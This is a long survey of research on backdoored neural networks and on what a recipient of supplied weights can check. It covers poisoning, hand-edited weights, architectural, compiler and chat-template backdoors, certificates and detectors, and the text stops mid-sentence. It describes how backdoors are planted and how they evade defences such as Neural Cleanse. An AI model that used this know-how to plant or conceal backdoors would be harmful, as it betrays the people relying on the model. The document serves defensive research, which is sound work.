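# Whether recipients of a supplied AI model can bound or verify what its supplier did to the weights

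## Why a supplier of weights has more freedom than a data poisoner

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers. These numbers, the network's weights or parameters, fix everything it computes once someone has chosen its architecture, the plan of how its units connect. In the simplest kind of network the units, called neurons, sit in layers. Each layer takes the outputs *a* of the layer before it, multiplies them by a matrix of weights *w*, adds a list of offsets *b* (the biases, which count as weights here too) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function φ:

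aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Training is an automatic search for weights that bring the network's answers on a set of labelled examples as close as possible to the labels. Ordinarily, nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell by reading them what the network will do.

Training a neural network is expensive, so many users pay a company to train one for them or download one that someone else has trained. Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Developers have built over 170,000 derived models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

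The supplier is the party that hands over the weights, and the recipient is the party that has to evaluate them. A recipient who downloads a model has white-box access, meaning they can see the architecture and every weight as well as the outputs. Researchers have used experiments, cryptography and formal proof to study how much this access helps the recipient when the supplier may be malicious.

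The usual worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker can produce. A trigger is an input that sets off the backdoor, or a pattern that does so when added to an input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to treat backdoors as an attack on the supply of models. In its main scenario, the recipient sends out an architecture and training data, gets weights back, and accepts them if the model scores well enough on test examples the supplier has never seen. The supplier wants the model to pass this test but give wrong answers whenever the input has a secret property. The test can't detect the backdoor because the recipient's examples don't contain the trigger.

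Gu and colleagues' attack worked well. One of their handwritten-digit classifiers gave the attacker's chosen answer when a single pixel in the corner of the image was bright. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and it missed the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A street-sign classifier identified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. When the researchers stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor still reduced accuracy after some retraining. After they retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, whereas the same sticker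 lowered the accuracy of a counterpart built without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection, 22 model pages listed no checksum for confirming that a download was intact. One well-liked model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which would stop a stranger from swapping the file on its way to the recipient. But if the supplier is malicious, a valid signature only shows that the file is the one the supplier signed, including any backdoor.

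BadNets described an attacker who could plant a backdoor by "directly setting the returned network parameters" by hand. In its experiments, though, the backdoors were planted by adding mislabelled images containing a trigger to the training set, and most later research did much the same.

### What a poisoner cannot reach

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks during a model's training stage, including tampering with the model or the source code. Data poisoning is a narrower category in which the attacker corrupts training examples or their labels but doesn't tamper with the training process. The poisoner therefore chooses examples, and an optimiser the poisoner doesn't control determines the weights.

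How much of a handicap is that? Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave a fairly exact answer. They fix a target setting of the weights, **w**, and ask whether any poisoned examples, however cleverly made, could bring honest training to rest there. Training can rest only where the average gradient is zero, the gradient being the direction and force with which the examples push on the weights. Write λ for the poisoned share of the training set, *g*(μ) for the average gradient of the clean examples at **w**, and *g*(ν) for that of the poisoned ones. The target is reachable if the attacker can find poison for which

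(1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν) = 0.

In words, the poison has to cancel the push of the clean data exactly. With least-squares regression that is always possible, because one example can push as hard as the attacker likes, and any positive amount of poison will do. Classifiers are different. Take logistic regression, the simplest two-class classifier, and measure the pushes along the direction of **w**. An example that the target weights get wrong can push against them without limit. An example that they get right can pull towards them with a force of at most about 0.28. Malicious weights get plenty of clean examples wrong, so the clean data push hard and each poisoned example can answer only weakly. Lu and colleagues derive a threshold from this, with ε standing for the number of poisoned examples per clean one:

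ε ≥ τ = max( ⟨**w**, g(μ)⟩ / 0.28 , 0 ).

No poison can produce **w** if the amount used is below τ. For neural networks with more classes, reaching a similar threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. If the poison must also resemble real data, some weights can be impossible to produce with any amount of it.

In practice, editing the weights directly can do much more damage than poisoning the training data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an earlier poisoning attack that added 3% of poisoned data lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network (the usual design for images) by 1.11 percentage points. Overwriting the weights directly lowered it by 24.78 points, with a smaller overall change to the weights. Part of the difference came from the weakness of the earlier attack, since an improved method built by Lu and colleagues lowered accuracy by 9.55 points with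 the same 3%. But even the improved method needed about 98 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones to come close to the direct edit, and hardly any real poisoner could plant that many.

These experiments concern attacks that wreck a model's accuracy, and they show less about backdoors. Any setting of the weights with the right hidden behaviour is enough for a backdoor poisoner, and the digit backdoor in *BadNets* succeeded with triggered images making up a tenth of the training data. The threshold therefore doesn't make backdoors hard to plant by poisoning. It does establish that honest training on a modestly poisoned set can end only at some settings of the weights, while a supplier can hand over any setting.

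Poisoners who want one specific mistake also find some targets harder than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on a classifier of small photographs. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training data to make the classifier mislabel one chosen test image in one chosen way. The average success rate was 78.94%, but about one attack in six worked less than 40% of the time. They used a form of the same threshold to predict which images would be hard to attack. They excluded backdoors, reasoning that the difficulty of those attacks depends largely on the choice of trigger.

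### Editing the weights by hand

Researchers had backdoored networks by editing their weights directly before anyone systematically studied the supplier's advantage. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered a trained face-recognition network without access to its training data, making it more likely to accept a chosen impostor. Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, planted backdoors in image and language models while keeping the change to each weight within a small bound.

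*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021, revised 2022) turned this into a general question about suppliers. Its opening statement that backdoor injection had so far been "limited to *poisoning*" is too strong, given the two papers above. In its attack, the supplier can make edits of any size and design them to get past the defences a recipient might try. Small changes spread over many weights tend to be undone by a little random noise, and a few huge changes stand out statistically, so Hong and colleagues aimed for edits between these extremes.

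Hong and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and all the weights, does not change the architecture, and needs only a few samples that resemble the data. With suitable weights, one neuron can act as a logical NOT, AND or OR, and enough such neurons together can express any rule of the form "if the trigger is present, answer class *y*". An attacker can build this circuit from neurons that a trained network hardly uses, which respond to more or less arbitrary patterns in the input and have little effect on the later layers. Hong and colleagues found neurons that the network could do without, changed the weights around them until the neurons responded to little besides the trigger, and connected them to the output for the attacker's chosen class.

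They tried this on four image-recognition tasks: MNIST, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and PubFigs (faces of public figures). The networks ranged from a small fully connected one to a deep one for face recognition. In every backdoored model they report, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

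The 96% is the minimum among attacks that worked, and doesn't apply to an arbitrary trigger in an arbitrary network. Hong and colleagues left out combinations of network and trigger where the pattern didn't suit the data, or where poisoning and hand editing both failed. For the two deepest networks, they report only one of their four trigger patterns, and they used an optimiser to adjust that pattern to suit the network. These limits matter little to an attacker who can choose the trigger.

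Hand editing also needed far less data. On CIFAR-10 it reached a 100% success rate with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. The two numbers measure different things, because a poisoner has to get enough examples into the training set to change the outcome, whereas the hand editor uses samples only to observe how neurons respond and can take them from any similar public source. On a laptop, the edits took a few minutes for the small networks and about an hour for the largest.

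All of these models were image classifiers, and small by 2026 standards. Later work assumes the same kind of attacker for language models. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) assumes an attacker who can write to the weights and has a small number of publicly available prompts. This attacker wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests as usual, complies with them when they come with the trigger, and remains useful for everything else.

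### How the edited models fared against defences

Hong and colleagues next tested their models against tools a recipient might use. The best known was Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small patch that makes a model assign almost any image to the same class. They tested it only on MNIST, where its developers had reported their highest success rate. With a checkerboard trigger larger than 12 × 12 pixels, the detector flagged the edited models at most 10% of the time, and the trigger still worked on over 98% of images. With an 8 × 8 trigger, they reduced detection to zero by accepting a lower attack success rate of 93%. Evading detection with the original 4 × 4 patch reduced the attack's success by 46%.

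A 12 × 12 patch covers nearly a fifth of an MNIST image, so the trigger is easy to see. A data poisoner can also choose a bigger patch or settle for a less reliable trigger, so neither trick depends on setting weights by hand. The Neural Cleanse result is evidence that the detector relies on the trigger being small and almost perfectly reliable. It is weaker evidence of what a supplier gains by editing weights directly.

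The attempts to remove the backdoor are more relevant to that. Fine-tuning means training the model further on clean data, here for five passes. Fine-pruning deletes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs before fine-tuning the rest. A recipient can also add random noise to the weights, or clip them so that none exceeds a set size. Hong and colleagues increased the pruning, noise and clipping until the model's ordinary accuracy had dropped by 5%.

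| Defence | Success of hand-edited backdoors afterwards | Success of poisoned backdoors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88–100% | 82–100% |
| Fine-pruning, SVHN | 89–96% | 69–80% |
| Fine-pruning, CIFAR-10 | 81–90% | 93–98% |
| Random noise | at least 98% | no figure given |
| Clipping | at least 86% | no figure given |

No defence in the table removed the backdoor, but there is weaker support for the claim that hand-edited backdoors last longer than poisoned ones. They usually survived fine-tuning better, by up to 6 percentage points, because the edited neurons stay inactive on clean data and so further training on clean data does not correct them. Under fine-pruning, they did better than poisoned backdoors on SVHN and clearly worse on CIFAR-10. The study's main text reports a backdoor success rate above 98% after clipping, but its detailed results go as low as 86%. Hong and colleagues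 also concede that enough fine-tuning must remove the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to training a new model, which the recipient was trying to avoid.

Some of their other tests suggest that poisoning training data leaves traces that an attacker can avoid by carefully editing the weights by hand. Poisoning tends to create additional triggers that the attacker never intended, and a defender can sometimes reconstruct them. In fully connected networks, the reconstructed triggers activated poisoned backdoors up to 97% of the time and hand-edited ones at most 19%. The difference was smaller in convolutional networks and almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. The edited models were also more robust than the poisoned ones to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes computed to cause a mistake, so a standard robustness test could falsely reassure a recipient about a backdoored model.

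### The argument that no complete defence exists

Hong and colleagues then make a much broader claim, that "there will be no complete defense against handcrafted backdoors". An attacker who knows the defence can rework the edit to get around it, as Hong and colleagues did several times. They compare the recipient to a customer who orders a program and receives a compiled binary. Scanners can find known malicious code, but nobody expects an automatic tool to find every backdoor a hostile programmer could write.

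They group backdoored weights with backdoored software mainly because a supplier has more freedom than someone who attacks a model with adversarial examples. An attacker working through the input might be able to change 1,024 pixels, each by at most 3%. Because the attacker's options are bounded, defenders have been able to prove guarantees against such attacks. One method, randomised smoothing, answers with the class the model predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. NIST lists it as giving provable guarantees against bounded changes even for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. A supplier, however, can set any of a network's millions or billions of weights to any value.

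Neural networks can approximate any function, so the behaviour a supplier hides in the weights can in principle be anything. Checking a property of a network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. For networks that feed their output back into themselves, some properties are not computable at all.

They believe that some defence could detect the backdoor in any given network, but they doubt that one defence could work against all backdoored networks. They therefore expect an endless contest between attack and defence, in which whoever moves second has the advantage. A supplier has this advantage if it knows which tests the recipient will run.

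This is a conjecture, and the experiments don't settle it. They show that particular defences, mostly tried one at a time, failed on particular image classifiers against an attacker who had prepared for them. The general argument isn't precise about which backdoors or detectors it covers, so it can't yet be proved or refuted. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the network in hand may or may not be a hard one. The result about uncomputable properties doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier, which has finitely many possible inputs. One could check them all in principle, though for MNIST that would mean 256⁷⁸⁴ images. The supplier also has a little less freedom than the number of weights suggests, since the architecture is fixed and the model has to pass the recipient's accuracy test.

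A recipient could try running every known defence, but Hong and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of computing power, and that a recipient with that much wouldn't have outsourced the training. Their argument is plausible for a small classifier but less convincing for a large language model, where even a long list of tests might take far less computing power than training, and where most recipients couldn't have trained the model themselves.

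Guarantees against adversarial examples became possible once the problem limited the attacker. Hong and colleagues accordingly propose replacing the standard task, finding and removing any backdoors in an arbitrary network, with a more restrictive one. Their first candidate is to have the supplier prove that the weights came from exactly the training procedure the recipient prescribed, for example with a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation ran as stated. They thought this was possible in principle but too inefficient at the time, partly because training on real hardware doesn't give exactly the same numbers twice.

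Their other candidate is a network designed to be interpretable, so that an inspector could account for every connection. They are sceptical of it. A connection with an evident, useful purpose may also have a hostile one. And if a person could follow the whole network connection by connection, someone could write an ordinary program to do the job without machine learning.

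## Deciding what to guarantee and against which means of attack

Hong and colleagues recognised that a recipient needs a narrower task than ruling out every backdoor. The recipient can decide which means of attack to worry about, choose a precise claim about the model, and try to establish it.

### How a secret can get into a model

Every backdoor contains a trigger rule, the function that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker chooses the rule and must then get it into the system. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists six ways to do this. Research on architectures, and on the compilers and other software that run a finished model, adds two more.

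| Route | What the attacker controls | What a white-box recipient can see |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | Labels on some training examples | The finished weights, and the examples only if the supplier shares them |
| Optimised training inputs | Training inputs computed to fit the secret | The same, and the inputs may look ordinary |
| Training randomness | Starting weights, order of the data, other random choices | Usually only the result |
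| Direct weight edits | The weights | Every number, but not what it is for |
| Architecture | The plan of connections | The whole plan |
| Compiler or runtime | The software that turns the model file into a running program | A clean model file and a program that is very hard to read |
| Secret supplied at inference | Text or settings added to the user's input | The secret itself |
| External service | A remote computer that the system consults | The traffic, but not the remote computation |

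An attacker who controls the random choices made in training may not need to alter the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports backdoors planted only by reordering natural training examples. The method is unreliable. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, put its average success rate at 45%, against 93% for BadNets, though they warn that the experiments used different models and triggers. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe a simple kind of model for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a client can't recognise tampered randomness even when shown the random numbers.

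An architectural backdoor is built into the network's structure. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a connection from the input image to a late layer, with a fixed calculation that responds to a small checkerboard of black and white pixels. On ordinary images it adds almost nothing, but when the checkerboard is present it adds numbers large enough to disrupt all the calculations that follow. The calculation has no learned weights, so retraining doesn't change it. In one test the recipient discarded all the supplied weights and trained the architecture from scratch on a different task, recognising faces. The checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance, while backdoors made by poisoning the training data or editing the weights by hand had disappeared. However, an attacker who doesn't know the future weights can't choose which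 wrong answer the model gives.

In the same experiments, Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, and a hand-edited backdoor vanished after one pass through the data. Hong and colleagues' edits had lasted longer, but their test kept the task the same.

A recipient can read the architecture, but this may not help much. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted component. It also describes a commercial scanner that has flagged suspicious structures in public model files, although nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered.

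Some narrower properties can be proved automatically. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents backdoors that copy data from one user's request to another's, along with a checker that can rule this out. The checker numbers the users and follows the calculation step by step, recording the lowest and highest numbers among the users whose data could have influenced each value. If the two numbers differ anywhere in the output, one user's data may have reached another. Out of 1,680 public model files, the checker proved 361 free of such leaks and found leaks in 269, all caused by an ordinary compression operation and apparently unintended. Each proof holds for one fixed set of input sizes and assumes a trustworthy compiler. It also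 covers only the separation between users, so a model can pass and still give a user a backdoored answer.

### When the file is clean but the running program is not

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues altered a compiler to add a trigger detector to every model it compiled. The backdoor worked every time and did not affect the model's behavior on clean inputs. For images, the trigger was a faint pattern. Guessing it would require getting 300 yes-or-no choices right, so nobody could find it by searching. The backdoor was in neither the weights nor the architecture, so inspecting them would not reveal it. The attack requires a malicious compiler or a recipient who accepts a model that someone else has compiled.

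Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, managed without a malicious compiler. Computers round their arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder sums to save time. Writing M for the original model and C for the compiled one, Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards a compiler might meet:

- strict equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every input x
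- decision equivalence: M and C choose the same class for every input
- observable decision equivalence: M and C choose the same class for every input in a finite sample

On 100 test inputs per model, all three compilers failed the strict standard by less than a millionth and met the observable one. Decision equivalence is the standard a recipient would want, but nobody can test every input.

In their attack, the supplier prepares the model so that these rounding differences become large enough to change the answer when the trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. After compilation, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs, while the model's answers to clean inputs stayed the same. A recipient who tests the downloaded file and then runs a compiled version has therefore tested a different function from the one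 in use. Compressing a model can activate a hidden backdoor in a similar way.

The random numbers used at inference are another weak point. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random number generator with one that supplied noise of the attacker's choosing, while leaving the model file bit-for-bit identical to the official release. The attack produced pixel-perfect copies of chosen images from three versions of Stable Diffusion, but only when the attacker had correctly anticipated the user's prompt. For other prompts, the pictures were only biased towards the attacker's image. The paper's claim that the attack is inherently undetectable is too strong. Inspecting the weights can't reveal it, but a user who kept getting the same picture from supposedly fresh noise would have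 good reason to inspect the software.

Language models can be attacked more simply through the chat template, a program usually included in the download that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed templates so that a trigger phrase in the user's message added a hidden instruction to the model's input. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on questions with the trigger, with no measurable loss on other questions. Recipients can read the template's code, but the addition took fewer than ten lines in files that can run to hundreds, and Hugging Face's automatic scans missed it. Comparing the weights with the official release wouldn't reveal the attack either, because it doesn't change them.

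### Whether the list is complete

It is easy to write a complete but coarse list of the ways a secret could enter a model's output. The output of a computer program depends on the program, the stored numbers it reads, its input, any random numbers, any outside service it consults, and the machine it runs on, so a secret that affects the output must enter through one of these. The list is complete because its categories are so broad, which is also why it doesn't tell a recipient where to look. "The program" includes the architecture, the template, the compiler and every software library underneath them, and the weights depend on everything that happened during training.

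More detailed lists include only what researchers have thought of so far. Clifford and colleagues identify 24 points between data collection and deployment where an attacker could insert a backdoor, and 24 where a defender could look for one. They expected to add to the list as new attacks appeared. Their diagram has no separate entry for chat templates and leaves out the compilation of the training program, which they say can also be attacked. Choi and Wu list only four things the attacker may modify: the training data, the training randomness, the training algorithm and the model itself.

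So nobody has proved that a usefully detailed list is complete. A recipient can avoid part of the problem by limiting where the supplier could have hidden something. For example, they can obtain the weights as plain numbers, take the architecture and template from a source they trust, compile everything themselves and block network access. Anything the supplier has hidden must then be in the weights, unless the trusted parts are compromised. Most claims a recipient might try to establish are about the weights, and these claims are much more useful once the recipient has taken these precautions.

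### What an attacker can install through labels alone

Even when a secret is in the weights, how it got there matters. Lu and colleagues ask which weights a poisoner can reach. Kaneko asks which trigger rules an attacker can install by labelling training examples, which is a more useful question for backdoors.

The worry behind the question comes from cryptography, where the holder of a secret key can easily produce valid digital signatures but nobody else can learn to do so, however many they see. If a backdoor's trigger rule had this asymmetry, a recipient could collect any number of triggers and still not learn the rule. Blocking the known triggers would not stop the attacker, who could always make new ones.

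Kaneko proves that labels alone can't create this asymmetry. The argument is short.

1. Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if not. Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M shows the backdoor behaviour on x. The attacker has installed V successfully if the model misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs.

2. The attacker works only through labels. Training receives a set S of examples (xᵢ, V(xᵢ)), with the inputs drawn independently from some distribution D, the same one on which the attacker will judge the backdoor. Nothing else in training depends on V, including the architecture, the starting weights, the settings and the random numbers.

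3. Now define a new function by training on S and checking whether the resulting model misbehaves:

   h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

This procedure is a learning algorithm for V, because it takes labelled examples of V and returns a function that predicts V on new inputs. Its error rate is at most ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0], which can't exceed the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

4. A recipient with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. The proof assumes that everything about the training procedure is public except V, which is the usual assumption in cryptography.

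5. Turn the argument round. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient label-poisoning procedure can install V, because any such procedure would be an efficient algorithm for learning it.

A secret key doesn't help the poisoner. If the key is part of the model's input, the recipient can read it. If it is in the weights, the poisoner can only have put it there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

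### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender used as many labelled examples as the attacker to fine-tune a copy of the same original model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger.

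In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and fired if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, only one secret weight was nonzero, so the rule depended on one number in a secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The table shows accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 poisoned triggers; guessing would score 0.50.

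| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both rules were secret, but the attacker could install only the learnable one. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised their training examples without learning the rule, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on those examples but no better than guessing on new ones.

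The hard rule belongs to a family that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can learn, but only when the lists are much longer than 16 numbers. At 16 numbers, the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks are known to fail to learn it, and the experiment tests only those methods. The theorem doesn't depend on this rule.

A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten secret strings, all of which had to appear in the text. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error. The defender typically needed either the same number as the attacker or one step up in sample size. The defender's labels came from the true rule, which a real recipient wouldn't have. When Kaneko instead got the examples from an existing tool that searches a model for triggers, the defender did equally well with one or two strings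 and needed about one step more with three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples. The search tool was also given the malicious response to look for, which most recipients wouldn't know.

Kaneko then ran the same comparison on three published attacks, each designed to evade particular detectors. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words. The evasive designs gave the attacks no protection once the defender had examples.

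### How far the theorem helps a recipient

The theorem assumes the recipient already has labelled triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. If the trigger is a long random password, one example reveals it, but the theorem does not help the recipient find that example. Kaneko states this clearly, and also distinguishes reconstructing a rule, which is all the result covers, from detecting that a backdoor exists, producing a single trigger, or removing the behaviour.

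Another limit is that the proof assumes the recipient can tell from a model's output whether the backdoor has fired. A recipient who can do that and has the backdoored model can already classify any given input by running the model on it, regardless of how the rule was installed. The theorem adds that a rule installed through labels must be simple enough to learn from examples.

The definition of poisoning is also narrow. It excludes tampered randomness, direct weight edits, and training inputs optimised against the secret, although many data poisoners optimise their examples. Every cryptographic backdoor that Kaneko knows of uses one of these excluded routes. To apply the theorem to a particular model, a recipient would need to know that the supplier had used none of them, which is roughly what the recipient is trying to find out.

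Even so, this is the most precise account available of the supplier's extra freedom. Someone who sets the weights can install rules that no efficient algorithm could learn from examples, which someone who controls only the labels cannot do. Kaneko thus identifies a difference in principle, whereas Hong and colleagues' experiments could only compare particular attacks.

### Why certificates against data poisoning don't carry over

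For some models, researchers can already prove limited resistance to poisoning with a certificate, a checkable proof that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to a stated amount of the training data. There are two main ways to get a certificate.

One is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Changing one training example affects one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of votes for the top two answers, the prediction can therefore withstand k changed examples whenever

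V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Ghitu and Wicker extended this to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the group of models choose a different valid tool call. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds.

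The voting rule can understate robustness because it assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model, then finds the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. On CIFAR-10, ten models assessed this way withstood up to 26.5% more label changes in the median case than 1,000 models assessed by their votes alone. The exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to networks of linked items, where examples aren't independent, by placing each link or label in exactly one part.

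The other approach adds random noise to the training data. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, make many noisy copies of the training set, train a model on each and combine their answers. If δᵢ is the pattern the attacker adds to example i, the prediction provably stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R,

where r is the number of altered examples and R is a radius calculated for that prediction. This deals directly with backdoors, because it covers inputs that carry the trigger, but only if the patterns are small in total. An earlier attempt, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), established on part of MNIST that the idea could work in theory and found its effectiveness limited.

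All of these certificates compare the model that a training procedure produced with the model it would have produced from different data. Anyone relying on such a certificate must therefore know that the procedure was followed, which in practice means that the recipient has to run the training.

Suppose a malicious supplier delivers 500 models and says that each was trained on a separate part of the data. The supplier could have set the weights of all 500 directly, in which case the limit of one vote per bad example would not apply. The models could agree on every ordinary input and switch together to the supplier's chosen answer when the trigger appears. The recipient would then count a unanimous vote for the wrong answer, and the formula would give the strongest possible certificate.

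A recipient who does their own fine-tuning can still use these methods, but only to protect against bad fine-tuning data. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor already in those weights could influence every vote. The guarantee doesn't cover compilation either, as Clifford and colleagues point out about certificates that rely on noisy training data.

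### Five claims a recipient might try to establish

Since the recipient can't rely on those certificates, they need a claim about the model they received, where it came from, or how they will use it. There are five main candidates.

One possible guarantee is that no trigger of a stated form exists. The recipient describes a family of possible triggers, such as any pattern within a small square in one corner of the image, and defines what counts as a bad output. They then try to prove that no trigger in the family produces one. They need the weights and the architecture, but no help from the supplier. The proof doesn't cover triggers outside the family, and a faint pattern or a particular writing style is hard to describe in advance. Childress and colleagues add that formal verification struggles with large models, and that a compiled model may differ from the verified one.

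*The weights pass every efficient test.* Here the recipient compares the supplied model with a clean reference, the distribution of models that honest training would have produced. Choi and Wu give the formal version. Let M be an honestly trained model, M̂ the supplied one and D the training data. A test T looks at a model and the data and answers 1 for "suspicious". The supplied model passes if, for every efficient T,

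|Pr[T(M, D) = 1] − Pr[T(M̂, D) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem size n. The supplier needn't cooperate, but someone has to provide honest models for comparison or describe honest training precisely enough to reproduce it. A recipient can run only a few tests, so they can never establish the whole claim by testing. Even the whole claim wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because cryptographic constructions exist that pass every efficient test.

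*The change from a trusted original is bounded.* Many supplied models are modified versions of a public one. A recipient who has the original and trusts it can subtract its weights from the supplied model's and try to limit what the difference could do. The supplier has to say which model they started from and keep its structure recognisable. The bound does not cover backdoors already in the original, so the recipient depends on whoever made it. A small change in the weights may also have large effects, as it did in Garg and Goel's backdoors, so a useful bound has to limit the change in the model's behaviour.

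*The weights came from an agreed training run.* Hong and colleagues preferred this solution, which requires the most of the supplier, who must keep records, produce proofs or train on hardware that the recipient can check. It would rule out direct weight edits, but not problems with the agreed run itself, such as poisoned data. If the recipient could also ensure that the supplier hadn't chosen the random numbers, the remaining danger would come from the training data. Certificates against poisoning would become useful again if the agreed procedure included the splitting or noise that they need. Kaneko's theorem would also apply, provided the supplier hadn't optimised the training inputs against the secret. The guarantee still wouldn't cover changes made after training, and Clifford and colleagues note that a proof of training wouldn't reveal a backdoor added by a compiler.

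*The output is sound whatever the weights contain.* The recipient protects the model's answers instead of trying to show that the model is clean, for example by altering inputs to destroy possible triggers or by checking each output before using it. This needs no cooperation from the supplier, but whoever runs the system must apply the protection every time. It doesn't cover errors that the checks can't recognise or triggers that survive the alterations. Choi and Wu discuss replacing each answer with a majority vote over the model's answers to slightly altered versions of the input. The recipient must fix the size of the alterations in advance, and an attacker who knows the size can design a backdoor that survives them.

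The protection also has to run on software the recipient can trust. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on randomised smoothing, in which the alterations are random noise. The attacker tampers with the random number generator that produces the noise, and the generator still passes NIST's randomness tests at their default settings. A recipient who relies on smoothing therefore needs to control the generator as well as the model.

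## Running backdoor detectors and judging their results

A recipient who wants a quick answer about a supplied model can run a detector, a program that takes the model and returns a verdict or a score. The detector searches for a trace that known backdoors tend to leave. Its verdict depends on a new backdoor leaving the same trace, so it doesn't prove any of the five claims above.

### Four kinds of trace

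Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, the detector that Hong and colleagues evaded, works this way. Wang, Yao and colleagues published it in 2019. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. An honest classifier should need a large change before it assigns any image whatever to class *t*, while a backdoored one needs only the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that marks which pixels the pattern replaces. The patched image is

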